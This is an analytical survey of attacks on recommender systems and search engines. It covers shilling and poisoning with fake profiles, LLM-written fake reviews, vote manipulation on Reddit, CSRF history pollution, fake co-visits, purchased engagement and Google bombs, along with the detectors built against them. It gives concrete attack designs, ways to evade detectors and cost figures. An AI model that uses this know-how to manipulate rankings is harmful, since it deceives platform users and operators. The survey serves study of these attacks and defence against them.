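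Each bot rated all 3,404 films. In the random attack, the bots' ratings of non-target films varied around the overall average of 3.6 stars. In the average attack, they varied around each film's own average, which MovieLens displayed. Adding 100 average-attack bots to 7,463 real users raised the predicted ratings of 22 target films by 1.3 stars in the user-based system, but by less than half a star in the item-based one. The average number of target films in a list of 40 recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.5 in the user-based system, and from 0.24 to about 0.5 in the item-based one.

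The item-based formula explains much of this difference. The predicted rating of item i for user u is

p(u, i) = Σ s(i, j) × r(u, j) / Σ s(i, j),

where j runs over the items most similar to i that u has rated, s(i, j) is the similarity between the two items, and r(u, j) is u's own rating of j. Fake profiles can change the similarities but not u's ratings. Since the prediction is a weighted average of those ratings, it can't exceed the highest of them. An attacker therefore has to make the target look similar to something u already loves.

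A segment attack promotes an item to the users most likely to want it, such as a horror film to horror fans. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, picked five well-known horror and suspense films, including *The Shining* and *Jaws*. Their fake profiles gave top ratings to films from this set and to the target, and the lowest rating to everything else. This made the target's ratings resemble those of the chosen films, so if a user had given *The Shining* 5 stars and a comedy 2, the target's predicted rating for her moved towards 5. In a dataset of 943 users, about nine fake profiles (an attack size of 1%) put the target in the recommendation lists of people who liked such films much more often than in other people's.

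| Attack | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Near the overall average | The overall average | Moderate against user-based systems, weak against item-based ones |
| Average | Near each item's own average | The averages of many items | Strong against user-based systems, weak against item-based ones |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for best-sellers, random marks for other items | Which items are popular | Similar to the average attack |
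| Segment | Top marks for one group's favourites, lowest marks for other items | What that group likes | Strong against item-based systems, mainly within the group |

Lam and Riedl had advised operators to prefer item-based methods, partly because those methods resisted shilling better. A year later, that advice held only against attacks aimed at all users. Their finding about films with few ratings has held up better. In the user-based system, the fewer ratings a film had, the more the attack increased its recommendations, so they suggested protecting new items with early ratings from critics or trusted volunteers.

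### Promotion through a second item

These early attacks typically needed fake profiles amounting to 1% or more of a site's users. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to use far fewer by promoting the target through a second item, which they call the trigger. A recommender is unlikely to suggest a target that doesn't suit the intended audience's tastes, so the attacker finds a trigger that is easier to promote to those people and makes the target appear to belong with it.

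The attacker first trains a substitute recommender on part of the site's data. For each candidate trigger item, the attacker takes one step towards an attack and measures how much it helps. The attacker picks the item with the largest improvement, puts it and the target into the fake profiles, and repeatedly adjusts the profiles' other items to promote the pair. Mao and colleagues then added these profiles to the data of three recommenders whose workings the attacker didn't know.

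The results below are for one of them, WRMF, which represents each user and item as a list of numbers and uses these lists to match users with items. The hit ratios are for lists of 20 recommendations.

| Dataset | Real users | Fake users | No attack | Earlier attack | Attack through a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 21,965 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.14% |
| Amazon arts and crafts | 19,008 | 9 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.73% |
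| Steam games | 31,971 | 15 | 0% | 0.12% | 0.83% |
| MovieLens films | 6,040 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Mao and colleagues say the fake users in these attacks make up 0.1% of users, but they count only the half of the data that the attacker used for planning. The ten fake book buyers make up about 0.05% of all users.

The attack raised a previously invisible book to a hit ratio of 1.14%, nearly 12 times an even share. The catalogue had 20,679 books, so if the recommender had divided its 20 recommendations per reader evenly among them, each book would have reached about 0.1% of readers. The attack targeted a cluster of readers with similar habits. When the attacker instead targeted a random third of all users, the hit ratio fell to 0.40%.

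The smallest results are unreliable. The hit ratios for the book cluster are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% probably represents 12 appearances in 1,050 lists. On MovieLens, a single fake user seemed to raise the hit ratio from 5.8% to 6.2%. But the recommender without fake users scored 5.4% in one comparison and 5.8% in another, a difference at least as large as the attack's apparent effect.

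### Fake profiles with written reviews

Many shops also display reviews, and some recommenders learn from their text. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack using fake profiles that contain both ratings and reviews. The attacker starts with the ratings of real users who bought products similar to the target and alters them slightly. To write a review for each rating, the attacker gives the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash the product's picture and description, three real reviews of similar products that gave the same rating, and a randomly chosen style instruction, such as writing as someone who cares about price. The attacker uses a practice recommender to estimate how well the profiles work and a practice detector to estimate how fake they look, and adjusts the profiles to do better against both.

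The main tests used fake profiles equal to 3% of the real users, or about 43 profiles on a dataset of 1,429 buyers of musical instruments. After the new attack on that dataset, WRMF put the target in the top ten for 63% of real users who hadn't already rated it, compared with 55% after an earlier attack whose reviews came from the older model GPT-2 and 26% after the random attack. On a sample from the review site Yelp, the new attack reached 25%. WRMF doesn't read reviews, so better text could help the attack only indirectly, through the ratings that the attacker tuned alongside the text. Yang and colleagues don't report the same percentage for WRMF without an attack, so the gain is hard to judge.

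Their tests on DeepCoNN, a recommender that does read reviews, are clearer because the target started at zero:

| Fake profiles as a share of real users | Musical instruments | Car products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 18% | 8% |
| 1% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| 3% | 56% | 46% | 26% |

On musical instruments, 0.5% is only seven profiles. These hit ratios are far higher than the 1.14% Mao and colleagues reported, but much of the difference comes from the setting. The instrument shop had only 900 products, so a list of ten recommendations covers over 1% of the catalogue. It also had few customers, so each had more influence on the model.

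### Fans who edit their playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner simulated fans promoting a song through real playlists, without adding fake users. They used a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States made between 2010 and 2017, and assigned between 0.001% and 2% of them to the fans. They then checked how often the retrained model recommended the song for other people's playlists. This measures the fans' influence on outsiders, whereas the collective-action guarantee of Hardt and colleagues covers only inputs that carry the group's own signal.

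They report amplification, which is the share of other playlists that receive the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists that the fans edited. Multiplying it by the group's size gives the song's actual reach:

| Share of playlists edited | Amplification, song placed after the rarest track | Reach | Reach with random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 22.8 | 0.5% | 0% |
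| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 16.4 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 10.7 | 2.1% | 0.9% |

Ten times as many fans produce roughly five times the reach, because each additional playlist helps less. In their introduction, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner link the highest amplification, 25, to groups with as few as 60 playlists, but in their results they report it for 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists. At that amplification, the song reached only about 0.6% of other playlists, though it was still recommended 40 times as often as an average song that appears equally often in the data.

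Larger groups do better by placing the song directly before a popular one, so that the model learns to suggest it wherever it would have suggested the popular song. This strategy starts to work when the group controls about 0.1% of playlists. At 2%, its amplification is 10, enough for the song to reach about a fifth of other playlists.

To find the rarest track in a playlist, fans need to know how common each song is in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested using the public stream counts on Spotify's website instead. Although these counts dated from 2024, a group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the amplification it would have had with perfect information. A group with 0.1% achieved about half.

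Songs at all levels of popularity lost recommendations to the promoted song, but no other artist lost nearly as much as the promoted one gained. For groups with more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's new recommendations replaced a recommendation that suited the listener. However, the test had only one group. If fans of a thousand artists did the same, they would compete for the same rare positions, and the small losses to everyone else would add up. The simulated fans were also a random sample of playlist owners. Real fans of one artist share tastes, so their playlists would probably place the song in a narrower range of contexts. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists, or an artist who is already famous, could use the same methods.

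### Detectors and attackers

Lam and Riedl acknowledged that their 2004 bots would be easy to catch because each rated 3,404 films, more than any real user would. But an operator who monitored only overall accuracy could miss them, because the attacks increased the average prediction error by at most 0.023 stars. Attackers then shortened their profiles, after Mobasher and colleagues found that the average attack worked against user-based systems with only a small subset of filler items.

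Defenders then turned to classifiers. Williams (2006) trained them on attributes of known fake profiles and studied how detection depended on the type of attack, the number of fake profiles and the number of filler items. Such a classifier learns what past attacks look like, which gives attackers a reason to invent new ones. Recent attackers, such as Yang and colleagues, also train against a detector while they design the profiles. Yang and colleagues showed that their fake profiles overlapped with real ones when plotted, and that a language model rated their reviews as more natural than the GPT-2 ones. They didn't test the profiles on an outside detector, arguing that existing ones use only ratings, so it isn't known how well the profiles would evade a detector that wasn't used in training.

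Mao and colleagues tested outside detectors. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake profile a higher suspicion score than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. An established detector scored at most 0.22, so it usually found the fake profiles less suspicious than real ones. Mao and colleagues present this as a sign that the attack is hard to detect, but a defender who noticed the pattern could reverse the scores and reach at least 0.78.

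A simpler detector, based on how often the items in a profile occur together elsewhere, scored 0.72 when every fake profile contained both the trigger and the target. Including both in only 30% of the fake profiles made the attack harder to detect, lowering the score to 0.61, but it also cut the hit ratio by nearly half, from 0.74% to 0.40%.

Small attacks are also harder to remove, because when fake profiles are rare, most of the profiles a detector flags may belong to real users. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fake profiles and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among the 21,965 book buyers, it would catch eight of the ten fakes and flag about 220 real customers. If fake profiles equalled 3% of real users, it would catch about 527 of them with the same number of false alarms. About 96% of the flagged profiles would be real in the first case and 29% in the second, so the operator couldn't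 safely delete everything flagged in either case.

Some recommenders also use age, gender or occupation, and a fake profile without these details looks odd. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) describes an attack that takes these details from real users and generates ratings to match. The paper uses two detectors. One spreads suspicion from known spammers to accounts that rated the same items, and ignores personal details. The other looks for unusual combinations of ratings and personal details.

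In all these experiments, researchers run a new attack against detectors that nobody has updated in response. Mao and colleagues suggest watching for sudden increases in how often two items occur together, particularly when one of them is unpopular, but leave testing this to future work.

### From a dataset to a live platform

Simulated attackers usually know a lot about the system. For their main results, Yang and colleagues assume the attacker has all the ratings and reviews on which the recommender trains. When the attacker had half of the data, the hit ratio on musical instruments fell only from 63% to 58%. Mao and colleagues also gave the attacker half of the data, from the same site. They warn that profiles designed on data from an unrelated site may work less well.

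Attack sizes given as percentages are also hard to translate into practical difficulty. Mao and colleagues consider a 1% attack on a large platform daunting, since it would take 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. But at the Cambridge index's prices, verifying 10,000 Amazon accounts costs only $1,200, and verifying the 500 needed for a 0.05% attack costs $60. Keeping the accounts is probably harder than buying them. Each needs a plausible history of purchases or views, and must escape removal until the recommender next trains. In the simulations, no fake profiles are removed. If a platform removed nine in ten, the attacker would need ten times as many accounts, and buying them in bulk might attract attention. Public datasets also lack much of what an anti-abuse team can check, such as payment details and network addresses.

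Nobody in a fixed dataset reacts to the new recommendations either. On a live site, people might ignore a bad product until it drops out of their lists, in which case the simulation overstates the harm. They might instead reinforce the attack. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people shifted their ratings towards the predictions they saw, even when researchers had manipulated them.

The choice of measure can change which attack looks worse. Against the item-based system, 100 average-attack bots moved predicted ratings by 0.47 stars, while 100 random bots moved them by 0.07. But the random bots increased the targets' presence in top-40 lists by 229%, compared with 117% for the average-attack bots. A hit ratio is closer to what users see than a predicted rating is, but it doesn't count clicks or sales. It can also hide harm to one small group, as in the segment attack, because the average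 across all users may be low even when that group's figure is very high.

Simulations are better at comparing recommenders and finding weaknesses than at estimating how much manipulation succeeds in practice. In a dissertation on such attacks, Seminario explained that researchers had relied on laboratory models because nobody had studied attacks "in the wild". One exception is *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, in which Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) used false co-visits against real sites. Lam and Riedl also looked for shilling on MovieLens, after a long-standing user became convinced that people were shilling new films there. They found no evidence of it, though attackers have little reason to target a film site that sells nothing.

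## Experiments on live platforms

Simulations can't show how real users and platforms respond to manipulation, so some researchers have added false signals to working services. In the best experiments, they choose at random which items receive the signal. A comment with an early up-vote often ends with a high score, but that may be because it was a good comment. When false up-votes are assigned at random, the comments that get them are on average as good as those that don't, so any later difference in score beyond chance comes from the vote.

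### A false first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran the best-known experiment of this kind, *Social Influence Bias* (2013), on a news site where users vote comments up or down. MIT News reports that it covered 101,281 comments over five months, and that the researchers can't name the site for legal reasons. According to iiab.live's copy of the Wikipedia article *Social influence bias*, they gave 4,049 comments a false up-vote and 1,942 a false down-vote, matching the site's usual ratio of up-votes to down-votes, and used the other 95,290 as the control group.

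The first person to see a comment with a false up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first viewer of a control comment, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Meta*, a post on the forum LessWrong. False up-votes also raised comments' final scores by an average of 25%, according to *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor's (2013) summary of his own work.

False down-votes had no lasting effect on average. Some users copied the down-vote, while others up-voted the comment to correct it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The site's users also tended to up-vote more than they down-voted, which probably helped comments recover.

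A false vote could change scores by changing people's opinions or by attracting a different kind of voter. The researchers could separate the two effects because they observed the same users many times. False votes in either direction drew more people into voting, but Taylor reports little evidence that they drew in different types of people. The false votes did change the share of up-votes within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The effect also varied with the topic and with whether users saw the opinions of friends or enemies.

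### When votes also decide who sees an item

The site in that experiment listed comments by time, so a false vote couldn't move a comment up the page as it can on Reddit, where scores affect the order. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a program that ran on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, it picked the newest post on the site and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, each with equal probability. A second program did the same with new comments on a post that was gaining popularity. Four days later, the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

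| | Effect of a false up-vote on the average score | Effect of a false down-vote on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 93,019 posts | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| 96,486 comments | No significant change | −37.4% |

This time, other users did not cancel out the false down-votes. Glenski and Weninger suggest that visibility explains the difference. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, so in a long thread a single down-vote may hide a comment from the people who would have countered the vote. The designers of GroupLens had warned about the same problem with low early ratings. For posts, extra visibility usually means a higher score, because most votes on Reddit are up-votes.

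A few posts receive thousands of points while most finish with two or fewer, so the averages are hard to measure precisely. Glenski and Weninger therefore repeated the comparison without the top 1% of posts and compared the whole distributions of scores. The effects on posts persisted, and the comparison of distributions also found a small benefit for up-voted comments. Posts with a false up-vote were 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points, but this figure is less certain because so few posts score that high. Results also differed between communities. The up-vote had a significant effect in only 22% of the 500 communities with the most posts.

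Timing mattered less than the researchers expected. A vote cast on a post after an hour had about the same effect as one cast immediately, but an up-vote cast on a comment after an hour had no significant effect.

### Tests with several fake accounts

A manipulator would normally use more than one vote. Vice describes a project, funded by Radio Free Asia, whose researchers opened fake Reddit accounts through web proxies and solved the sign-up puzzles by hand. They easily got posts onto the front page of r/netsec, a forum on computer security. They had less success on the busier r/worldnews, but could still push a post down from 70 points to 30. They advised down-voting a post as soon as it appears, so that its score falls too low for users to see it. The researchers later apologised for the experiment.

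The Daily Dot reports a similar test in which an old promotional video for the Netflix series *Narcos* reached first place within two hours on r/videos, which had more than 13 million subscribers. Neither test had a control group, so the tests show that manipulated posts can reach the top but not how much of the rise was due to the fake votes. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) examines the same problem.

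Genuine voters can also change their behaviour when someone openly asks them to. Nieman Lab (2017) describes an experiment by Nathan Matias on r/worldnews, in which a comment at the top of the discussion encouraged readers to check the facts in tabloid stories. On average, stories with this comment received 49.1% of the score of stories without it, a much larger change than a single false vote caused. When the comment also encouraged readers to down-vote, it had no significant effect.

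### Polluting one person's results

An attacker can also falsify the history a service uses to personalise a user's results. Xing, Meng and colleagues did this in *Take This Personally* (2013) with cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send hidden requests to another site. The visitor's history then includes YouTube videos they never watched or Google searches they never made. The attack changes only that visitor's results, so the attacker has to lure each victim to the page.

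On Google, they tested two kinds of personalisation. One used a person's last few searches and the other used the person's whole search history.

| Service and accounts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, new accounts | A video from the chosen channel appears among the suggestions | 100% |
| YouTube, 22 volunteers | The same, in all three viewings | 64% |
| Google, recent searches | A page already in the top ten moves up | 44% |
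| Google, recent searches | A page moves from the second or third page of results to the first | 28% |
| Google, whole history | A page already in the top ten moves up and stays there | 17% |
| Google, whole history | A page moves from the second or third page of results to the first and stays there | Under 1% |
| Amazon, new accounts | A best-seller appears among the recommendations | About 78% |

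On YouTube, the attack always worked on accounts that had no genuine history to outweigh the false one, but among volunteers with long histories it worked for 14 out of 22. Genuine history mattered less on Google. When the researchers repeated their successful attacks on the accounts of ten volunteers, 97% of the attacks based on recent searches still worked, as did 78% of those based on the whole history.

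The attacks that worked best on Google also wore off fastest. False recent searches affected results for at most ten minutes or four further searches, whichever came first. After attacks on the whole search history, though, 72% of a sample of promoted pages kept their new positions after 60 more searches. Xing and colleagues tried 25 sets of false searches for each page and counted a success if any worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often than the table suggests.

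They also promoted a new YouTube video of their own. They made two videos and had volunteers watch one after the other, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views and was enough for YouTube to associate them. After a false view of one, YouTube listed the other first among the suggestions beside 80 of 114 test videos. New accounts without the false view never saw the other video suggested, so the attack must have caused the recommendation.

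On Amazon, the success rate depended on the product. It was only 5% for gift cards, partly because Amazon favoured its own gift cards. Among randomly chosen products, it was lower for less popular ones because Amazon had fewer links between them and other products.

These figures describe the services as they were in 2013. Xing and colleagues acknowledged that each company could block their method fairly easily, for example by requiring every request to carry a secret code from its own site. This would also stop the company from collecting genuine activity on other sites, which it might want for personalisation.

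### False co-visits

Many sites show a large number of visitors the same list, such as "people who viewed this also viewed". The site builds the list from co-visits, in which one person looks at two items in the same session. In a 2017 study, Yang and colleagues manipulated these lists by repeatedly opening pairs of pages, which they could do without access to other people's browsers.

The formula that YouTube had published for recommending related videos makes unpopular videos easy to promote. It divides the number of co-visits between two videos by the product of their view counts, so if two videos have the same number of co-visits with a third, the less-watched one scores higher. Suppose the last place in video A's list belongs to video B, which has 5,000 views and 100 co-visits with A. A new video with 500 views and no co-visits with A overtakes B after 11 false co-visits, which also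 raise its view count to 511, because 11/511 is greater than 100/5,000. A's view count is left out here because both scores are divided by it. YouTube excluded videos with very few views.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack for three weeks on five sites, randomly choosing 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each. They used one computer and a service, at about $10 a month, that disguised its location. Their program varied the time between visits and, on YouTube, played each video for about three minutes. It made about 2,400 false co-visits to YouTube every 12 hours, then checked which lists had changed and replaced targets that weren't working.

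On YouTube, the average promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, over half of those the program targeted. Results on eBay were weaker, partly because eBay doesn't show how often people have viewed an item, so the program wasted co-visits on bad targets. eBay also gave much more weight to registered users, so the researchers had to open ten fake accounts. On Yelp, the average promoted restaurant appeared in more than 20 lists, and on LinkedIn the average profile appeared in about 15.

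The attack also worked on Amazon, but once a product had sold about five times, the site replaced the product's viewing-based list with one based on purchases. Yang and colleagues left those products out of their results. Purchases are much more expensive to fake than views, so the switch probably protects popular products.

For each promoted video, the videos whose lists changed had over 600,000 views in total. Those were past views, so they don't measure how many people saw the new recommendation, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone clicked on it. They also compared each list before and after the attack without tracking a control group of untouched items. A random video is unlikely to enter 200 lists by chance, but an item could easily disappear from a list without an attack, so the demotion results are less convincing.

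Some real users would have seen false recommendations during the test. Yang and colleagues kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the study was exempt from ethics review. When they tested personalized recommendations on YouTube, they used 25 fake accounts as victims.

### Buying fake engagement

Since 2019, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga has tested what buyers of fake engagement can get from commercial sellers. Its researchers publish harmless, non-political posts from fake accounts, buy reactions to them and count how many of those reactions remain weeks later.

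In the first test, researchers paid €300 for more than 54,000 interactions on 105 posts, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO CoE’s experiment*. In 2024, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €58 for about 24,000 interactions on 44 posts. That is roughly 180 interactions per euro in the first test and 420 in 2024, though the mix of interactions differed and comments cost several times as much as likes or views.

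For the 2025 edition, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ordered reactions to 126 posts on seven platforms. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 fake accounts. They report a cost of €252, but give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so the price per reaction is uncertain.

The share of fake engagement that remained after four weeks has fallen on most platforms:

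| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% |
| TikTok | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% |
| X | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% |
| VKontakte | – | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100% |

The improvement on TikTok is uncertain because the text of the 2025 edition gives 83% instead of 68%.

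Platforms also removed more of the accounts behind the engagement, an average of 50% after five weeks in 2025, compared with about 15% in 2024. Part of the increase came from VKontakte, a Russian social network, whose removal rate rose from 2% to 96%. Without VKontakte and Bluesky, the 2025 average was 40%. But deleting an account doesn't necessarily delete its likes and comments, and most of the fake engagement on VKontakte remained.

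Fake engagement can also affect a post well before four weeks have passed. In 2024, 93% of the order arrived within a day, and Glenski and Weninger found that one vote in a post's first hour can affect its score four days later. Removing a fake like after three weeks may therefore be too late to prevent its effect. Slower delivery may help more than late removal. On average, about 76.5% of the 2025 order arrived within three days, down from 96% in 2024.

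These tests measure whether fake engagement stays on the platform, not whether the platform counts it when ranking posts. The vote experiments measured the effect of a vote, but used only one per item. Neither design shows how much extra reach €10 of fake likes would buy.

The 2025 test also covered advertisements, where the platform distributes the post. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements run from fake accounts, which received 206,234 views. They then bought comments on the advertisements for €121. Those on Instagram received more than three times the number ordered, while TikTok let none through and Facebook almost none.

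### The price of a verified account

Anyone who wants to control the accounts directly has to get them past phone verification. Sellers offer to receive the text message for a new account and pass on the code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge index, which records the daily price of this service for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* lists average prices of 8 US cents for Facebook and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, in addition to the prices for X, Instagram and Amazon. Accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram cost more because other users can see the phone number.

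Verifying a fake account can cost more than the advertised price because some attempts fail. When the University of Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90% of the time. If a buyer pays for every attempt, a 21% success rate raises the cost of each verified account to nearly five times the advertised price. Much of the difference in success rates came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which platforms can block more easily.

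The index and the NATO tests aren't independent of each other. Trementum, which helped develop the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, also carried out the 2024 and 2025 NATO experiments, and the 2025 edition takes its verification prices from the index. The prices in both also leave out the cost of replacing accounts that platforms delete.

### From small tests to long campaigns

Researchers keep these experiments small to limit the harm, but small attacks are harder to detect. Glenski and Weninger were confident that Reddit counted their votes, partly because their program didn't favour any author, topic or forum, whereas vote spammers usually do. A campaign to keep one product or politician at the top for months has to support the same target repeatedly. This gives the platform more evidence of manipulation, so brief tests may overstate how well a long campaign would work.

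Attackers can respond by making a large campaign look like many small ones. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues thought their 2024 test had probably escaped detection because it was small, and warned that others could split their orders between several sellers. Yang and colleagues' program also adapted, but only by looking for easier targets while the sites' defences stayed much the same. None of these experiments followed an attacker and a platform as they responded to each other over several rounds. The closest was in 2025, when the NATO researchers showed TikTok a sample of their posts. TikTok removed the fake engagement from those posts but left it on the others.

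Sellers use the same accounts for many customers, so splitting orders doesn't hide every connection between them. Accounts that reacted to the harmless test posts in 2025 also followed Indian politicians and promoted videos of Chinese military parades. By checking which posts the same accounts promote, a platform could trace many small orders to the same seller, even if each looks unremarkable on its own.

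## Search engines: Google bombs and click manipulation

Groups have been manipulating search engines since the late 1990s, so search companies have had far longer to respond than the sites in most live experiments. In the US Department of Justice's call notes, *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim names the three fundamental signals Google uses to judge whether a page suits a query: anchors (links from other pages), the body of the page, and clicks. The page's owner writes the body, but other people supply the links and clicks. Groups can therefore organise to change them, and the first groups to do so used links.

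### Links and the words in them

On a scale where the average page has a rank of 1, a common version of PageRank gives page p the rank

r(p) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σ r(q)/L(q),

where q runs over the pages that link to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. A blog with a rank of 1 and 20 links therefore adds 0.85/20, or 0.0425, to the rank of each page it links to.

This rank is the same for every query. Google also uses anchor text, the wording of the links to a page, to work out which queries the page suits. Search Engine Land's *Google Kills Bush’s Miserable Failure Search & Other Google Bombs* gives the example of Amazon, which ranks well for "books" partly because thousands of good links to it use that word. Anchor text also helps people find relevant pages that never use the words in their query.

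A Google bomb relies mainly on anchor text. Suppose 300 blogs like the one above link to a politician's official biography with the same insult. Together they add 12.75 to its rank, an increase of only about 0.3% if the biography already has a rank of 5,000. But if no other important page has many links with that insult, the biography becomes the best match for it. The campaign only has to supply the anchor text, because genuine links to the biography have already made it important.

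### From pranks to "miserable failure"

In 1999, a Google search for "more evil than Satan himself" returned Microsoft's home page first. The first Google bomb with a known creator came in September 2000, when the humour magazine Hugedisk linked an obscene insult to a shop selling George W. Bush merchandise. The magazine's attempt to attach an insult to a site about Al Gore failed. In April 2001, Adam Mathes coined the term "Google bombing" in an article about getting other bloggers to link to a friend's website with the words "talentless hack".

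Later campaigns had a range of aims:

| Year | Search term | Page the campaign promoted | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | "miserable failure" | Bush's official biography | Mockery |
| 2004 | "Jew" | Wikipedia's article | To displace an antisemitic site |
| 2004 | "Filipina" | Sites such as the Filipina Women's Network | To displace mail-order bride sites |
| 2005 | "masendav" (Estonian for "dismal") | The Estonian Centre Party's home page | Mockery |
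| 2006 | Names of Republican candidates for the US House | Neutral or critical articles about them | To influence the midterm elections |
| 2009 | "провал" (Bulgarian for "failure") | The Bulgarian government's website | Mockery |

The blogger George Johnston started the "miserable failure" campaign in October 2003, and it had succeeded by December. Craig Silverstein, Google's director for technology, told *The New York Times*, "We just reflect the opinion on the Web, for better or worse." He said the campaign hurt no users because it hadn't displaced any clearly legitimate page for that phrase.

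The search journalist Danny Sullivan, who tells this history in Search Engine Land, disagreed on both points. He estimated that the campaign had used a few hundred links at most, which could hardly represent the opinion of millions of web users, and he thought it had pushed aside legitimate pages. Dick Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, had used the phrase to attack the Bush administration. In two weeks, his campaign site fell from third to eighth as other pranksters promoted pages about Hillary Clinton, Jimmy Carter and Michael Moore for the same phrase. An *Atlantic Monthly* article about Gephardt's use of it fell from second to fifth.

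By September 2005, Bush's biography also ranked first for "failure" alone. Google now described the campaign as the work of pranksters and placed an ad on the results page linking to an explanation. It still refused to change the results by hand, arguing that such pranks didn't affect the overall quality of its service. Two months later, Sullivan found that "failure" brought the White House website more visitors from Google than any other search term. This is evidence that the bomb drew traffic, but many of the visitors were probably curious about the joke, so it doesn't show that the bomb changed anyone's opinion of Bush.

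### The 2007 fix

On January 25, 2007, Google announced an algorithm that reduced the effect of many Google bombs, so that searchers would usually see articles and discussions about the prank instead of the targeted page (Moulton and Carattini, 2007, *A quick word about Googlebombs*). Moulton and Carattini described the change as small, since there were fewer than a hundred well-known Google bombs. These rarely affected common queries, because a bomb works best when no relevant results compete with it.

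Google acted to protect its reputation. Moulton and Carattini wrote that more people had come to believe that the results were Google's opinion or that staff had chosen them by hand. In the comments on his post *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, mentioned a steady flow of emails from people who believed this.

Google didn't explain how the algorithm recognised a bomb. Sullivan pointed out that it couldn't ignore anchor text, or require a page to contain the words used in links to it, without losing many good results. He guessed that Google looked for a sudden increase in links with the same wording, especially where no authoritative site already ranked well for those words.

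When Google made its change, the links to Bush's page still kept it first for "miserable failure" at Yahoo and Microsoft, and second at Ask. So the page fell at Google because Google had changed something, not because bloggers had removed their links. The comparison doesn't show whether Google used an algorithm, as it said, or edited the results by hand, as some commenters on Cutts's blog suspected.

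The fix covered only campaigns that promoted somebody else's site. Cutts explained that a parody page stayed at the top for "french military victories" because its owner wanted it to rank for that phrase. He classed this as ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO), the business of raising a site's position in search results. His definition depends on what the site's owner wants rather than on whether people coordinated. Readers also noticed that Adobe's page still ranked first for "click here", apparently because so many sites, without needing to coordinate, used those words to link to its software.

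Around January 2009, Cutts wrote in *Detecting Googlebombs* that Google used two algorithms. One searched Google's whole index for bombs. Because this was a large job, Google ran it only about five or six times in 2008. The other ran all the time and reduced the effect of any bomb the first had found.

Cutts was responding to a question about Barack Obama. In September 2006, the White House had redirected Bush's biography to a general page about US presidents, so Obama inherited the old links when he took office in January 2009. Sullivan reported that the page ranked for "failure", and within hours it no longer did. When Sullivan asked how automatic the fix was, Cutts replied that Google had rerun the detection algorithm because of the public discussion. It had found the "failure" bomb and a new one, "cheerful achievement", that a well-wisher had created for Obama.

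An earlier run, apparently in December 2008 (the dates in Cutts's explanation are inconsistent), had missed "failure". Google had left that result alone, which Cutts presented as evidence that staff accepted whatever results the algorithm produced. He thought changes in the web's links, or in how Google collected pages, could explain the miss. Sullivan added that the original fix had failed once before, when Bush's page itself contained the word "failure".

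Even if the detection was fully automatic, people decided when to run it, so they could defuse a well-publicized bomb sooner than an obscure one. Bombs in smaller languages seem to have lasted longer. The Estonian Centre Party still ranked first for "masendav" in 2011, although Google had designed the algorithm to work in many languages. The Bulgarian bomb, which came two years after the fix, had an unusual advantage because the government had mistakenly barred search engines from reading its site. Links were therefore the main evidence of what the site contained.

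### Commercial link spam

Sellers have more reason than pranksters to manipulate links, and they target popular queries. They have bought links, built networks of sites that link to one another, and posted links in comments. One of Cutts's readers described companies that gave website owners free visitor counters, each containing a link to a site the company wanted to promote. The more careful companies varied the anchor text so that a search for one phrase wouldn't find all the links.

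Google allows paid links if the site marks them so that they don't count towards rankings. In April 2012, it launched the Penguin update, which demoted sites that broke its rules, particularly with artificial links. Google estimated that the update would noticeably affect about 3.1% of searches in English, so these violations were a much larger problem than a hundred Google bombs.

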